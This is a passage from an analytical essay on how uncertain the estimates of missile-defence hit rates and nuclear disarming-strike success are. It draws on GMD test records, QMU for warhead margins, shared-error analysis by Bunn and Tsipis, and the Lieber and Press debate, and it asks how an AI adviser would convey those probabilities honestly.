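| Since the last miss, in July 2013 | 4 of 4 | 100% | 47% |
| Since the first interceptors went into service in 2004 | 7 of 12 | 58% | 32% |
| All 20 | 12 of 20 | 60% | 39% |
| All 20, with the 2006 test as a miss | 11 of 20 | 55% | 35% |

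"More than a decade" is true only if the period goes back to June 2014, which gives the agency a fourth hit, but the lower limit on the hit rate is still under 50%. The complete record has a similar lower limit, but it also rules out very high rates, which four hits in four tests cannot do. If GMD had hit 90% of the time throughout, eight or more misses would occur in only about one in 2,400 series of 20 tests.

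GMD may well have improved. If the 12 hits and 8 misses came in random order, the last four tests would all be hits about 10% of the time. The four straight hits are therefore mild evidence of improvement, and weaker than they look, because the agency chose to single out the last four tests after seeing the results. The engineers' repairs are further evidence, though it is hard to quantify how strong.

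To show a hit rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence, the agency would need 29 successes without a failure, because 0.9²⁸ is just above 5% and 0.9²⁹ is just below it. With one miss, it would need 46 tests. At three tests a decade, 29 tests would take almost a century. The American Physical Society puts the price of a test at $200 million to $300 million, so 29 would cost about $6 billion to $9 billion. Tests of other weapons are much more frequent. The Navy fires its Trident II missile about five times a year, so it would reach 29 tests in about six years. The Army's THAAD, a defence against shorter-range missiles, had hit in all 16 of its tests by August 2021, but 16 hits are only enough to show a hit rate of at least 83% with the same confidence.

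A leader may still want a single number. One old method, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed in the 18th century, starts by treating every hit rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After *s* successes in *n* tests, the probability of success in the next test is then

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

The last four tests alone give 5/6, or 83%, and all 20 give 13/22, or 59%. Counting each test before 2014 as half a test gives 64%. These figures apply to one interceptor in one more test of the usual kind. An adviser could defend any of them if it explained how much weight it gave the older tests, but it couldn't defend 100%. In a real attack the crew would fire four or five interceptors at each object, which helps less the more likely they are to all fail together.

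### Tests under easier conditions

All these calculations are about the next test, and they apply to a real attack only if it would resemble the tests. More tests of the same kind would narrow the estimated range for the hit rate in tests, but would not show how far that rate falls when an enemy is trying to get through.

Vice Adm. James Syring, then the agency's director, told Congress that the May 2017 test was an "exact replica" of a North Korean attack on the United States. Two critics, Grego and Wright (2018), reconstructed the flight paths in *Incremental Progress but No Realistic Capability*, using the warnings that the military had issued to ships. They estimated that the target could have flown at most about 5,800 kilometres, which is far enough to reach Alaska from North Korea, but not Hawaii or the other 48 states. The mock warhead is very steady in the agency's video, whereas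 a real North Korean warhead might wobble or tumble, which would make its infrared signal fluctuate and the homing harder. The agency had also placed a floating radar near the flight path to stand in for radars in Alaska, which resolve much less detail.

Syring also had reasons for his view. The target flew faster and farther than any in earlier GMD tests. The GMD crew did not know exactly when it would launch, and they fired only one interceptor, though in a war they would fire several. So the test was harder than reality in one respect and easier in several others, and nobody has measured the combined effect of these differences.

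The American Physical Society found similar limits across the whole series. The agency timed every successful test so that the sun lit the target brightly against a dark background. Only two tests used targets of intercontinental range, and no test has involved several missiles arriving at once. When there were decoys, they were much brighter or dimmer than the warhead, and engineers had programmed the interceptor to use that difference. The Society also thinks the agency has a reason to keep the tests easy, because they are the most visible sign of whether the system works and are meant to deter potential enemies.

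Suppose the agency ran 29 perfect tests, so that everyone accepted a 90% hit rate against attacks like the ones tested, but there was a 50% chance that the enemy would use decoys unlike any that GMD has faced. If nobody knows the hit rate against those decoys, the chance of a hit in the real attack is between 45% (0.5 × 0.9) and 95% (0.45 + 0.5). A thirtieth test with the old decoys would hardly change either limit, but one with realistic decoys might change them a lot.

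The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, deals with this problem by describing what GMD has done, without giving a percentage. Its report on the 2025 fiscal year, *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, credits GMD with a demonstrated capability against a small number of missiles with ranges above 3,000 kilometres and simple countermeasures, when the full set of sensors is working. DOT&E also wants independent checks on the simulations that are supposed to cover the rest. The year's only GMD exercise against an intercontinental-type target, in June 2025, ended with a simulated interception.

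An AI adviser could follow DOT&E's example by naming the conditions in the same sentence as the number. The tests can support a statement such as "About 60% to 80% for one interceptor against a single, sunlit warhead with simple decoys". If the leader needs a number for a real attack, the adviser has to add its own judgement about the enemy, and should say so. According to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026), the Pentagon has stopped publishing DOT&E's reports. An adviser that learns mainly from public documents may therefore know less about later tests than about those up to 2025.

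### Margins for warheads that nobody may explode

Under the test ban, engineers at the weapons laboratories can't assess a nuclear warhead by counting successful tests, so they estimate how far it is from failing. The laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore developed a method for this in the early 2000s, called quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU).

The engineers divide the explosion into stages and choose a quantity for each stage that has to stay above some minimum. In a modern warhead, for example, a first nuclear explosion (the primary) has to release enough energy to set off a second, larger one. The engineers estimate that energy with computer models, which they have checked against laboratory experiments and the old nuclear tests. The margin, *M*, is the amount by which the estimate exceeds the minimum. The uncertainty, *U*, covers the possible errors in both. If *M*/*U*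 is well above 1, the engineers are confident that the stage will work.

Suppose a primary should release 10 units of energy and the secondary needs at least 7. The margin, *M*, is 3. If the uncertainty, *U*, is 1.5, the ratio of *M* to *U* is 2. If the metal then ages in a way nobody understands well, *U* might grow to 4. The best estimate would still be 10, but the ratio would fall to 0.75 and the engineers could no longer vouch for the warhead. They could study the ageing to reduce *U*, or they could increase *M*, for example by changing the primary's tritium boost gas more often, since half of the tritium decays about every 12 years.

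The laboratories used this kind of reasoning to estimate how long the plutonium cores of warheads will last. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, reviewed the work in 2006 and agreed that most types of core should last at least 100 years. In 2008, a committee of the US National Academies judged QMU a sound and valuable framework, but found that the laboratories were not applying it uniformly and asked them to define and document their uncertainties better.

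An adviser needs consistent definitions to turn a ratio into a probability. Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, and *M*/*U* is 2. If *U* is one standard deviation, the stage has about a 2.3% chance of falling short. If *U* is two standard deviations, the chance is about 0.003%. These probabilities differ by a factor of about 700, and the adviser can't tell from the ratio alone which is right. Often neither is, because part of *U* is expert judgement about the limits of a model, and such judgements don't specify a normal distribution.

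*U* also covers only the problems that somebody thought of. In February 2005 a GMD interceptor stayed in its silo because a support arm failed to retract. An engineer could have calculated excellent margins for the rocket, the sensors and the steering without thinking about the arm. For warheads, the laboratories can at least look back on the explosions before the ban, in which unexpected problems had a chance to appear. So an adviser may infer from a high ratio that a design close to the version exploded in a test has room to spare against a listed problem, but not that the list is complete. The inference about room to spare also gets weaker with each change that takes a warhead further from the tested version.

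Margins, meaning how close each test came to failing, can still improve an estimate for a missile defence. A record of hits and misses doesn't distinguish a comfortable hit from a lucky one. When a Navy interceptor destroyed an intercontinental-range target in November 2020, the agency's director said that it had needed more sideways steering than in any earlier test. If the interceptor had little steering left, it might have missed a slightly harder target. GMD's glancing blow in 2006 was also closer to failure than the word "hit" suggests. An adviser with access to such measurements could learn more from four successful tests than from the score of 4 out of 4 alone.

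QMU can help with only some parts of a disarming strike. Engineers can compare the pressure a nuclear explosion would put on a silo with the pressure the silo can withstand. They can do little similar analysis for finding mobile launchers, because the enemy decides how well the launchers hide and can change this overnight, so there is no fixed minimum from which to measure a margin.

### Why testing can't show very high reliability

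An attacker would need 2,995 tests without a failure to show, at 95% confidence, the 99.9% success rate per target that a disarming strike may require. At Trident's rate of five tests a year, this would take about 600 years.

Computer scientists had the same problem with aircraft software. Airliner designers had begun to let computers control flight, and the usual target for the most critical functions was no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued that testing could never establish such a rate before the aircraft went into service.

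Their main calculation is simple. Suppose a system has run for *t* hours without failing, and the person assessing it began with no opinion about its failure rate. The probability that it will run for another *s* hours without failing is then

*t* / (*t* + *s*)

If *s* equals *t*, this probability is one half. A thousand hours without a failure therefore justify only even odds of another thousand without one. The rule for separate trials is nearly the same. Under Laplace's assumption, four hits in a row give a 5/9 chance, or about 56%, that the next four will all be hits. It would take about 400 hits in a row to be 99% sure of the next four.

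Engineers already have some evidence about a system before they test it. They know the physics, have built similar systems and have checked the design. Littlewood and Strigini accepted this as evidence and examined the main kinds, including experience with earlier products, good development methods and mathematical proof. They concluded that each can support a moderately strong claim, but that none is enough to establish a rate as low as one failure in a billion hours. A proof can show that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification correctly describes what will happen in flight.

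A short test series adds little to a strong prior opinion. Suppose an adviser thinks it equally likely that a weapon succeeds against 99.9% of its targets or against 95%. The probability of the higher figure rises from 50% to 54% after three successes, and to 81% after 29. An adviser that is nearly certain of 99.9% after three tests must have been nearly certain beforehand, and the leader should ask what that earlier certainty was based on.

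A few tests can refute a very high reliability figure much more easily than they can confirm it. If a weapon really succeeded 99.9% of the time, there would be only a 2% chance of any failure in 20 tests, so a single failure would be strong evidence that the figure was too high. But an adviser couldn't justify claiming 99.9% just because all 20 tests succeeded. Littlewood and Strigini advised avoiding designs that need such reliability. For a leader, this would mean preferring a plan that can survive a few failures to one that depends on having none.

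## Errors shared by every weapon in a strike or defence

A plan that can survive a few failures is safer only if the weapons are unlikely to fail together. American submarines went to war in 1941 with the Mark 14 torpedo, which ran about three metres deeper than crews set it, so it often passed under its target. The Navy had tested it with practice heads lighter than the real warhead. A captain who fired four torpedoes at a ship in case one or two missed gained little if all four ran too deep.

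The torpedo's depth fault is a shared error, one that affects many weapons, sensors or shots at once. An adviser can multiply the chances of separate failures only if the failures are independent, meaning that learning about one doesn't change the probability of another. A captain who saw the first torpedo pass under the ship had good reason to think the second was more likely to miss.

### Four interceptors and one set of decoys

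Suppose a crew fires four interceptors at a warhead, and each has a 55% chance of hitting it, which is close to GMD's record in tests. If the interceptors fail independently, the chance that all four miss is 0.45⁴, or about 4%, so the chance of at least one hit is about 96%.

Now suppose there is a 30% chance that the enemy has decoys that fool every interceptor. Each interceptor can still have a 55% chance overall, if it hits 79% of the time when the decoys don't work and never when they do. The chance of at least one hit is then

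0.7 × (1 − 0.21⁴) ≈ 0.70

The chance that the warhead gets through has risen from 4% to 30%, although the figure for a single interceptor hasn't changed. The chance is slightly higher if the 55% comes from tests against simple decoys, because it then applies only when the enemy's decoys don't work. The overall chance of a hit would then be 0.7 × 0.96, or 67%, which leaves a 33% chance that the warhead gets through.

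Firing eight interceptors would reduce the risk from 4% to 0.2% if each failed independently. With the decoys, the risk stays at 30% however many interceptors the crew fires. A leader who relied on the first calculation might buy more interceptors when learning about the decoys would be more useful.

The adviser should also update its estimate during the attack. In the example where each interceptor has a 55% chance of hitting overall, a miss by the first is evidence that the decoys work, which lowers the second's chance to 26%.

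### How sure a Soviet planner could have been in 1983

In 1977 the Soviet Union began testing a much more accurate guidance system for its missiles. Many American strategists concluded that the Soviets would soon be able to destroy most of the 1,000 American Minuteman missiles in underground silos. They called this the "window of vulnerability", and it became the main justification for a new generation of American missiles.

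In *The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack* (1983), Bunn and Tsipis asked how confident a Soviet planner could have been in such an attack. They began with the idealised calculation, in which each warhead had a 63% chance of destroying a silo and the attacker sent two. If the two were independent, the chance of destroying the silo was 1 − 0.37², or 86%. They then assumed that a quarter of the missiles would fail, which reduced the figure to 72%, in line with the 70% to 75% that the US Joint Chiefs of Staff were citing. Starting from 72%, they changed other assumptions, first one at a time and then all together.

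| Assumption | Silos destroyed |
|---|---|
| Every missile works | 86% |
| A quarter of the missiles fail | 72% |
| As above, and accuracy is 10% worse than expected | 66% |
| As above, but reliability is 10% worse than expected | 67% |
| As above, but the explosions are 25% less powerful than expected | 66% |
| As above, but the silos are 20% harder than expected | 68% |
| As above, but the first explosions disrupt later warheads | 65% |
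| All five go badly | 45% |

Each of the five changes looks small on its own, reducing the share of silos destroyed by between 4 and 7 percentage points. Together they reduce it by 27 points, and the attack destroys fewer than half of the silos.

Most of these mistakes would affect every weapon in the attack in much the same way. Nobody had ever exposed a missile silo to a nuclear explosion, so if the attacker had underestimated the strength of one silo, it had probably underestimated the others too. The Soviet Union flew most of its test missiles about 6,500 kilometres, while many wartime flights would have been nearly 10,000. American test warheads came down over a Pacific lagoon where the air is unusually calm. More tests of the same kind would not have corrected for these differences.

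### Two thousand trials or one

Bunn and Tsipis's key point is that errors shared by the whole force do not average out. When an error varies at random from one warhead to the next, an attack with 2,000 warheads contains 2,000 independent trials of it, so good and bad luck largely cancel out. An attack contains only one trial of a shared error, and that trial can easily come out badly. For example, a planner who has placed one silo 20 metres too far south on a map has probably misplaced its neighbours in the same way.

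A formula shows how quickly even a weak connection between weapons limits the averaging. Suppose that each of *n* weapons has an error with variance *σ*², a measure of its typical size, and that the errors of any two weapons have a correlation of *ρ*. The variance of the average error is

*σ*² [*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*]

The second term in the brackets shrinks as the number of weapons grows, but the first does not. If the correlation is only 0.1, the errors of 2,000 weapons average out no better than those of about 10 independent ones.

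Shared errors greatly widen the range of likely results. If each of the 1,000 silos had an independent 72% chance of being destroyed, the total would fall between about 69% and 75% in 95 out of 100 attacks. Bunn and Tsipis thought the range should be 50% to 90%, nearly seven times as wide. They called it "grotesquely misleading" to give the probable result to two significant figures without mentioning the uncertainty.

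Their 45% did not include a large shared aiming error. They calculated that an error moving every warhead's average point of impact by about 280 metres would by itself reduce the 72% to 50%, and would reduce the 45% to 31%.

AI simulations have the same limitation. The Heritage Foundation (2026), a Washington think tank, generated hundreds of simulated conflicts and had a single language model control both sides, partly for internal consistency. Hundreds of runs can show how much the results vary by chance, but if the model overrates one side's missiles, it probably does so in most of the runs. Likewise, a leader who asks one AI adviser the same question a hundred times can learn how consistent the adviser is, but does not get a hundred independent opinions.

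### Cautious for the attacker or for the defender

Planners who are unsure of a number often choose a cautious one, but which number is cautious depends on their side. A defender unsure how accurate the enemy's missiles are should assume that they are very accurate, while an attacker unsure about its own should assume that they are less accurate than in tests. Bunn and Tsipis called the attacker's kind of estimate "attack-conservative", and complained that American officials rarely made one. Congress and the public usually saw estimates for a nearly flawless attack.

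A cautious American in 1983 could therefore have said that the Soviet Union might destroy almost 90% of the silos, while a cautious Soviet planner could have counted on destroying only about half. Both estimates would have been reasonable, because an American deciding whether to protect the silos needed to know how bad an attack could be, while a Soviet leader considering an attack needed to know how badly it could go wrong.

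An AI adviser could easily confuse assumptions that are cautious for an attacker with those that are cautious for a defender. If it learned mostly from documents by people who feared an attack, its figures may overstate the chance that an attack would succeed. That error would be safe for a defender but dangerous for a leader considering a strike. In missile defence, the Missile Defense Agency's 100% figure would be a cautious assumption for an enemy planning to get past GMD, but a reckless one for the country that GMD protects.

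The adviser therefore has to tell the leader whether a number is its best estimate or a cautious one, and which side the caution favours. It also must not combine several cautious assumptions and present the result as likely. Bunn and Tsipis accepted that large unfavourable errors in everything at once might be unlikely, though they thought the individual errors they had assumed were modest.

In a rough calculation, cautious allowances for error in accuracy, reliability, explosive power and silo hardness lower the attacker's result by 6, 5, 6 and 4 points, or 21 in total. If the four errors are unrelated, a bad result on one will often come with a good result on another, so an equally cautious allowance for all four together is the square root of the sum of the squares of the separate allowances, or about 11 points. Disruption from earlier explosions can only hurt the attacker, so the calculation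 should start from 65%. Subtracting 11 points gives 54%.

A Soviet leader told that 45% was the likely result would have been misled, though in a safer direction than one told 86%. But the four errors may be related. Easy test conditions could make both accuracy and reliability look better than they are, and the proper allowance would then be between 11 and 21 points.

### When shared error makes complete success more likely

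If a disarming strike has a 99% chance of destroying each of 100 targets, and failures are independent, it has a 37% chance of destroying them all. Suppose instead that the 99% is an average of two possibilities that the planners think are equally likely. If the attacker's weapons have a hidden flaw, the chance of destroying each target is 98.1%, and if they don't, it is 99.9%.

| Success rate per target | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives | Chance that four or more survive |
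|---|---|---|---|
| 99%, failures independent | 1 | 37% | 2% |
| 99.9%, no flaw | 0.1 | 90% | Almost zero |
| 98.1%, flaw | 1.9 | 15% | 12% |
| 99.9% or 98.1%, equally likely | 1 | 53% | 6% |

The possible flaw raises the chance of complete success from 37% to 53%, but also triples the chance that four or more weapons survive. The average number of survivors is one either way. Failures with a common cause tend to cluster, so more attacks leave no survivors and more leave several. Clustering hurts a missile defence that needs only one of its interceptors to hit, but can help a strike that needs every weapon to succeed.

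An adviser that assumes independence can be too confident or not confident enough. If each of 100 targets has a 99% chance of being destroyed, the chance of destroying all of them could be anywhere from 0 to 99%, depending on how the failures are related. It would be 99% if the weapons always succeeded or failed together, and 0% if exactly one weapon failed in every strike, with each weapon equally likely to be the one that failed.

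The leader also needs to know that the 53% is an average of two cases, a 90% chance if there is no flaw and a 15% chance if there is one. If the leader needs a probability above 80%, as before, the leader would not strike at 53%. An inspection that found out whether there is a flaw could change that decision, but a more precise estimate of the average would not.

The effect of shared error also depends on how many surviving weapons the leader could accept. Tom Sauer argues in *The Short Shadow of U.S. Primacy?* (Lantis, Sauer and colleagues, 2007) that one accurate and invulnerable weapon is enough to deter an attack. In *Revealed Preference and the Minimum Requirements of Nuclear Deterrence*, Boyd (2016) draws a similar conclusion from the effort the United States puts into preventing even one nuclear explosion by terrorists. Boyd also reports that Lieber and Press disagree, saying that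 history gives little support to the idea that the mere possibility of losing one city will always deter a country.

The possible flaw lowers the chance of an acceptable result from 98% to 94% if the leader would accept up to three survivors, but raises it from 37% to 53% if the leader would accept none. So the adviser can't tell whether its independence assumption is too optimistic until the leader says what counts as success.

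### The argument that disarming strikes have become feasible

Lieber and Press have made the best-known case that such strikes are now much more likely to work. In *The End of MAD?* (2006), they used a simple model of a nuclear exchange to argue that the United States could conceivably destroy the long-range nuclear forces of Russia or China in a first strike. Boyd reports that they used a separate model to put the chance of destroying all 20 of China's silo-based missiles at "well above 95 percent".

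Their later work concentrates on accuracy and sensors. Lieber and Press (2017) estimate that an American submarine-launched warhead had a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985, and that the best one had an 80% chance in 2017. Their Belfer Center policy brief, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, puts the 2017 figure at about 90%. The difference probably comes from the missile reliability they assume, since the article treats 80% as the traditional assumption and 90% as more realistic. They also say that drones, radar satellites and sensors left on the ground can now watch for mobile launchers for long periods, while earlier aircraft and satellites caught only glimpses.

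Greater accuracy reduces the effect of some shared errors. Bunn and Tsipis calculated in 1983 that if Soviet missiles became twice as accurate, an attack would destroy more than 80% of the silos even with unfavourable errors in the other assumptions. An error of 10% or 20% makes little difference when a weapon is twice as accurate as it needs to be. The range Bunn and Tsipis gave for 1983 would therefore be too wide for attacks on silos today.

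Lieber and Press (2016) acknowledge in *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict* that jamming, enemy defences and bad weather can make weapons less accurate in a war. Each could affect many weapons at once. They answer that a nuclear weapon can miss by some distance and still destroy a hardened target, which a conventional weapon usually can't do.

But Lieber and Press's calculations depend on other things the weapons would have in common. In their model, each warhead hits, misses or fails to work. The attacker makes up for failures by sending more weapons, which helps only if the failures are largely independent. Lieber and Press note that most nuclear-armed countries keep several types of missile and warhead, partly to guard against a flaw in one design. A flaw shared by the attacker's weapons could make both the first warhead and the spare fail.

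Lieber and Press describe their results as "simply the output of a model" and list factors it leaves out, including the skill of the attacking forces, the accuracy of the intelligence and the enemy's ability to launch its missiles before the attack arrives. Each of these could affect most of the targets at once. They therefore say that their calculations are more informative about trends than about the exact vulnerability of a particular arsenal. That is a reasonable use of the model, but a leader who asks about a strike wants to know about a particular arsenal.

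Small shared risks matter a great deal when the claimed probability is high. If failures were independent, each of the 20 Chinese missiles would need a 99.7% chance of being destroyed for the chance of destroying them all to reach 95%. A one-in-ten chance that China had enough warning to launch even one missile would limit the overall probability to at most 90%, however good the weapons were.

Surprise was the main point of dispute over the 2006 work. Podvig (2006), in *Speaking of nuclear primacy*, objected that Lieber and Press had modelled an attack without warning, whereas Soviet and Russian planners had always expected a period of tension first, which would give them time to disperse their forces. Lieber and Press replied that their finding concerned Russia's peacetime posture, and their own article had said that a strike on an alerted Russian arsenal "would still likely fail". Both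 sides thus accepted that the result depended heavily on whether Russia was on alert, which would be the same for every target. If a strike has a 95% chance of success with surprise and a 10% chance without it, and the chance of surprise is 70%, the overall chance of success is about 70%.

Podvig also disagreed with Lieber and Press about Russia's mobile missiles. Lieber and Press had heard from a few experts that at times none of the missiles were on patrol. Podvig thought there was very little evidence about patrols, and that assuming there were none was a stretch. An attacker who got this wrong would be wrong about a whole group of missiles, and more accurate warheads would not help.

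The evidence on finding hidden weapons is even thinner than the evidence on silos. In *Article Review 88*, Ludvik (2017) finds the argument about sensors persuasive in general, but points out that secrecy forced Lieber and Press to rely on Cold War data about Soviet submarines. Lieber and Press based their analysis of mobile launchers on North Korea's road network, and they admit in a footnote that the results don't carry over directly to much larger countries such as Russia and China. In *New Era or New Error?* (Snyder, Pelopidas and colleagues, 2019), Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas object that Lieber and Press give no technically valid basis for their claim as it applies to American missile submarines.

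Shared error can favour the attacker when weapons are hidden. Lieber and Press call concealment a "fail deadly" strategy, because an enemy that discovers how to find one hidden weapon may soon be able to find them all, and the country that owns them may not know. An adviser could therefore be badly wrong in either direction about a hidden arsenal, and couldn't work out which direction by counting the launchers.

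Lieber and Press give an adviser good reason to raise its estimate for each silo whose position it knows. To estimate whether the whole strike will succeed, the adviser also has to consider conditions that affect every weapon. Suppose the strike has a 90% chance of success if the enemy has no warning, the attacker has found every weapon, and the attacker's weapons share no hidden flaw. The adviser puts the chances of these three conditions at 80%, 85% and 95%, and assumes that the strike fails if any of them doesn't hold. Multiplying all four numbers gives the strike a 58% chance of success.

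But this calculation assumes that the three conditions are independent. A leak could both warn the enemy and lead it to move its launchers, so that two conditions failed together. If the adviser doesn't know how the conditions are related, the chance that all three hold is between 60% and 80%, and the strike's chance of success is between 54% and 72%.

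## The chance that the simulation itself is wrong

An adviser that gives a strike a 90% or 95% chance of success may well have taken the number from a simulation, a computer program that plays out the strike many times and counts how often it succeeds. The program contains assumptions about the weapons, the targets and the enemy. If the strike succeeds in 95% of the runs, it has a 95% chance of success provided those assumptions are right. The leader needs to know the chance of success given that some of them may be wrong, so the adviser should state that number.

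### Correcting the simulation's figure

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain how to get from one number to the other. They were writing about catastrophes such as an accident at a particle accelerator, but their method works for any event. Let *X* mean that the strike succeeds and *A* that the simulation is sound. The strike can succeed with a sound simulation or with an unsound one, and these cases cannot both happen, so their probabilities add up:

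*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* | *A*) × *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X* | not *A*) × *P*(not *A*)

Here *P*(*X* | *A*) is the probability of success if the simulation is sound, which is all that the 95% tells the leader. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the simulation is sound, and that the strike has a 40% chance of success if it is not. Then

0.95 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.76 + 0.08 = 0.84

The adviser should say that the strike has an 84% chance of success. That is only 11 points below the simulation's 95%, but the chance of failure has more than tripled, from 5% to 16%. Three quarters of that 16% comes from cases in which the simulation is wrong, and more runs can't explore those cases. Even if the strike had succeeded in every run, the adviser could not have put its chance of success above 88%.

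The correction matters most for extreme probabilities. Ord and colleagues give the example of a scientific report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall probability is about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. They add that such a small chance of error would hardly change an estimate of 10%. But the chance that a model of a war contains a serious flaw is much higher than one in a thousand, so for a strike the correction matters even when the estimate is 95%.

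### Where the 80% and the 40% could come from

Ord and colleagues divide soundness into three parts: the theory, the model and the calculations. For a bomb aimed at a bunker inside a mountain, the theory is the physics of how a heavy object breaks through rock. The model applies that physics to this bomb and this mountain, and the calculations are what the computer does with the model. If the theory has a 99% chance of being good enough, the model 85% and the calculations 95%, the simulation has about an 80% chance of being sound.

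Whether a simulation is good enough depends on the question. Newton's physics is wrong about electrons but accurate enough for a falling bomb. A simulation might likewise predict reliably whether the bombs will hit, but not whether any launcher will survive.

Ord and colleagues cite some evidence on how often people make mistakes in calculations. Hospital studies found that 1% to 2% of drug doses were wrong, and a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found errors in about 11% of the statistical results. Small risks also add up over a long argument. If a simulation relies on 30 assumptions, and each has an independent 1% chance of being badly wrong, there is a 26% chance that at least one is.

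The best evidence would be the team's own record. If eight of its last ten simulations had come close to what later happened, 80% would be a reasonable starting estimate of the chance that the next one would also come close. Few teams have such a record for strikes, because most of the operations they simulate never take place.

To estimate the 40% chance of success if the simulation is wrong, the adviser can use the record of similar attacks. About half of the surprise attacks on enemy air forces considered earlier succeeded. The adviser can also list the simulation's most likely flaws and estimate the chance of success under each. If the strike would have a 10% chance with the launchers' positions wrong and a 70% chance with the bunkers harder than expected, and these flaws are equally likely, the average is 40%.

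Ord and colleagues argue that crude values are better than none, though they agree that accurate ones are very hard to get. A sceptic could still object that mixing these guesses with a careful 95% can only make it worse. But an adviser that repeats the 95% unchanged is also guessing, because it in effect puts the chance of a sound simulation at 100%. The table shows how much the other guesses matter.

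| Chance that the simulation is sound | Success 20% likely if it is not | Success 40% likely if it is not | Success 60% likely if it is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 87.5% | 89.5% | 91.5% |
| 80% | 80% | 84% | 88% |
| 60% | 65% | 73% | 81% |

Every figure is below 95%, so the adviser can be fairly sure that the correction should be downward, but much less sure how large it should be. A leader who needs a probability above 80% would strike in six of the nine cases. The adviser should therefore show the leader the inputs as well as the result. A general who thinks the 80% input for the simulation is too low can then explain why.

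Another objection is that doubt about a simulation could just as well raise the estimate. It can when the figure is moderate: if the simulation had given the strike a 20% chance, the same correction would have raised it to 24%. The correction moves the estimate towards what the adviser would believe if the simulation were wrong, which is nearly always lower than a figure as high as 95%.

A second simulation can help if another team builds it independently. If each has an 80% chance of being sound, and both give 95%, the chance that both are unsound is 4%, and the corrected estimate rises to about 93%. But the teams will often have used the same intelligence reports about the enemy, so a mistake in those reports would make both simulations wrong.

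### Checking a simulation against the world

Running one simulation more often does much less. After 10,000 runs, the result might be 95% plus or minus 0.4 percentage points. A leader could easily mistake the 0.4 for the whole uncertainty, but it covers only the luck of the draw inside the program. If *b* is the gap between the simulated and the real chance of success, *p* the simulated chance and *n* the number of runs, the typical error is

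√(*b*² + *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

With a gap of 11 points, the typical error is 11.2 points after 100 runs and 11.0 after 10,000.

The American armed forces check their simulations in three stages. In verification, engineers check that the program does what its designers intended. In validation, they compare its results with the real world to find out how accurate it is for a particular use. In accreditation, an official certifies the program as acceptable for that use. A program that correctly applies a wrong theory of how rock behaves would pass verification but should fail validation.

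Validation can change the 80% chance that the simulation is sound. Suppose a sound simulation correctly predicts the result of a bomb test 95% of the time, and an unsound one 50% of the time. After one correct prediction, the chance that the simulation is sound rises from 80% to 88%, and after three it is about 96%. But the chance rises only if the tests could have exposed the flaw. A simulation that is wrong about the layout of an enemy bunker may still correctly predict tests on an American range, so those predictions would leave the chance at 80%. Engineers also can't count old tests as successful predictions if they adjusted the program to reproduce them.

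Much of this work is missing for American missile defences. DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office, listed the need for adequate, accredited simulations among the top five challenges in its report for the 2025 fiscal year. The Missile Defense Agency had sped up independent accreditation, but it still lacked an accredited model of Patriot, which defends against shorter-range missiles and aircraft, and validated models of the debris that an interception leaves behind. Debris matters in an attack by several missiles because sensors may have to pick out the remaining warheads among the fragments.

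The agency needs data from realistic flight tests to validate these models, but DOT&E found that it often designs its tests to demonstrate a new capability instead. DOT&E wanted the agency to fly interceptions against realistic targets before running the simulations that count towards an official assessment. It also said, as it had since 2021, that enemies develop missiles faster than the agency can build targets and computer models to represent them.

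The agency had been developing an end-to-end simulation of the entire defence, but cut its funding in the 2024 fiscal year and did not restore it in 2025. DOT&E considers a full assessment of the defences impossible without such a tool. An adviser asked how they would cope with a large attack would therefore have to combine separate models of radars, interceptors and command systems, and nobody may have checked whether those models work together correctly. Recent combat has provided some of the missing evidence. The agency studied how its systems performed, and DOT&E called the analysis highly valuable, but DOT&E had no access to the Army's data on how Patriot performed.

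### Doubts about validation

In a 1994 paper in *Science*, the historian of science Naomi Oreskes, with Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz, argued that nobody can fully validate a model of a natural system, such as the flow of groundwater. Unmeasured outside influences can always affect these systems, and several different models may fit the same observations. Agreement with observations therefore supports a model without proving it true.

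Two programs might both reproduce every test of a bomb in concrete and limestone, yet one might predict that the bomb will go 50 metres into the target mountain and the other 35. The tests can't show which is right. Supporters of validation can reply that a model need only be accurate enough for a stated purpose, as the Pentagon's definition implies, but for an untestable operation that purpose is to predict something nobody has observed.

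Combat models have a further problem, which Paul Davis and Donald Blumenthal described in *The Base of Sand Problem*, a 1991 paper for the research organisation RAND. They argued that the Defense Department was spending on ever more elaborate simulations while doing too little research on combat itself. Better computers and graphics could then make the results more convincing without making them more accurate. Some forecasts for the Gulf War that year put American deaths in the thousands, but about 150 Americans were killed in action. Forecasts can therefore overstate an attacker's losses as well as understate them.

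Erica Thompson and Leonard Smith call the world inside a simulation "model-land", and their paper *Escape from Model-Land* (2019) describes two ways out of it. When people make the same kind of forecast repeatedly, such as tomorrow's weather, they can compare the model with what happens. Otherwise, experts have to judge how far the model's results apply to the real world, and say how likely it is to mislead. The United Nations' climate panel used this kind of judgement in 2013. It took the range of future warming that covered 90% of its model results and called the range "likely", which in its vocabulary means a chance of at least 66%. Readers could therefore see that the panel had discounted the model results.

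An AI adviser could treat a simulated strike the same way. It would also have to explain the discount, or the leader might suspect that the adviser lowers every figure by habit.

### Estimates that people later checked

Past errors in physics give some idea of how large the discount should be. Physicists who measure a constant, such as the speed of light, publish an error range with it, and later measurements show whether the range was wide enough. Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff studied these ranges in 1986 and found that they had often been too narrow. In 1941, for example, the American physicist Raymond Birge recommended a speed of light of 299,776 kilometres per second, plus or minus 4. The modern value is about 299,792, so Birge's figure was wrong by four times the stated error.

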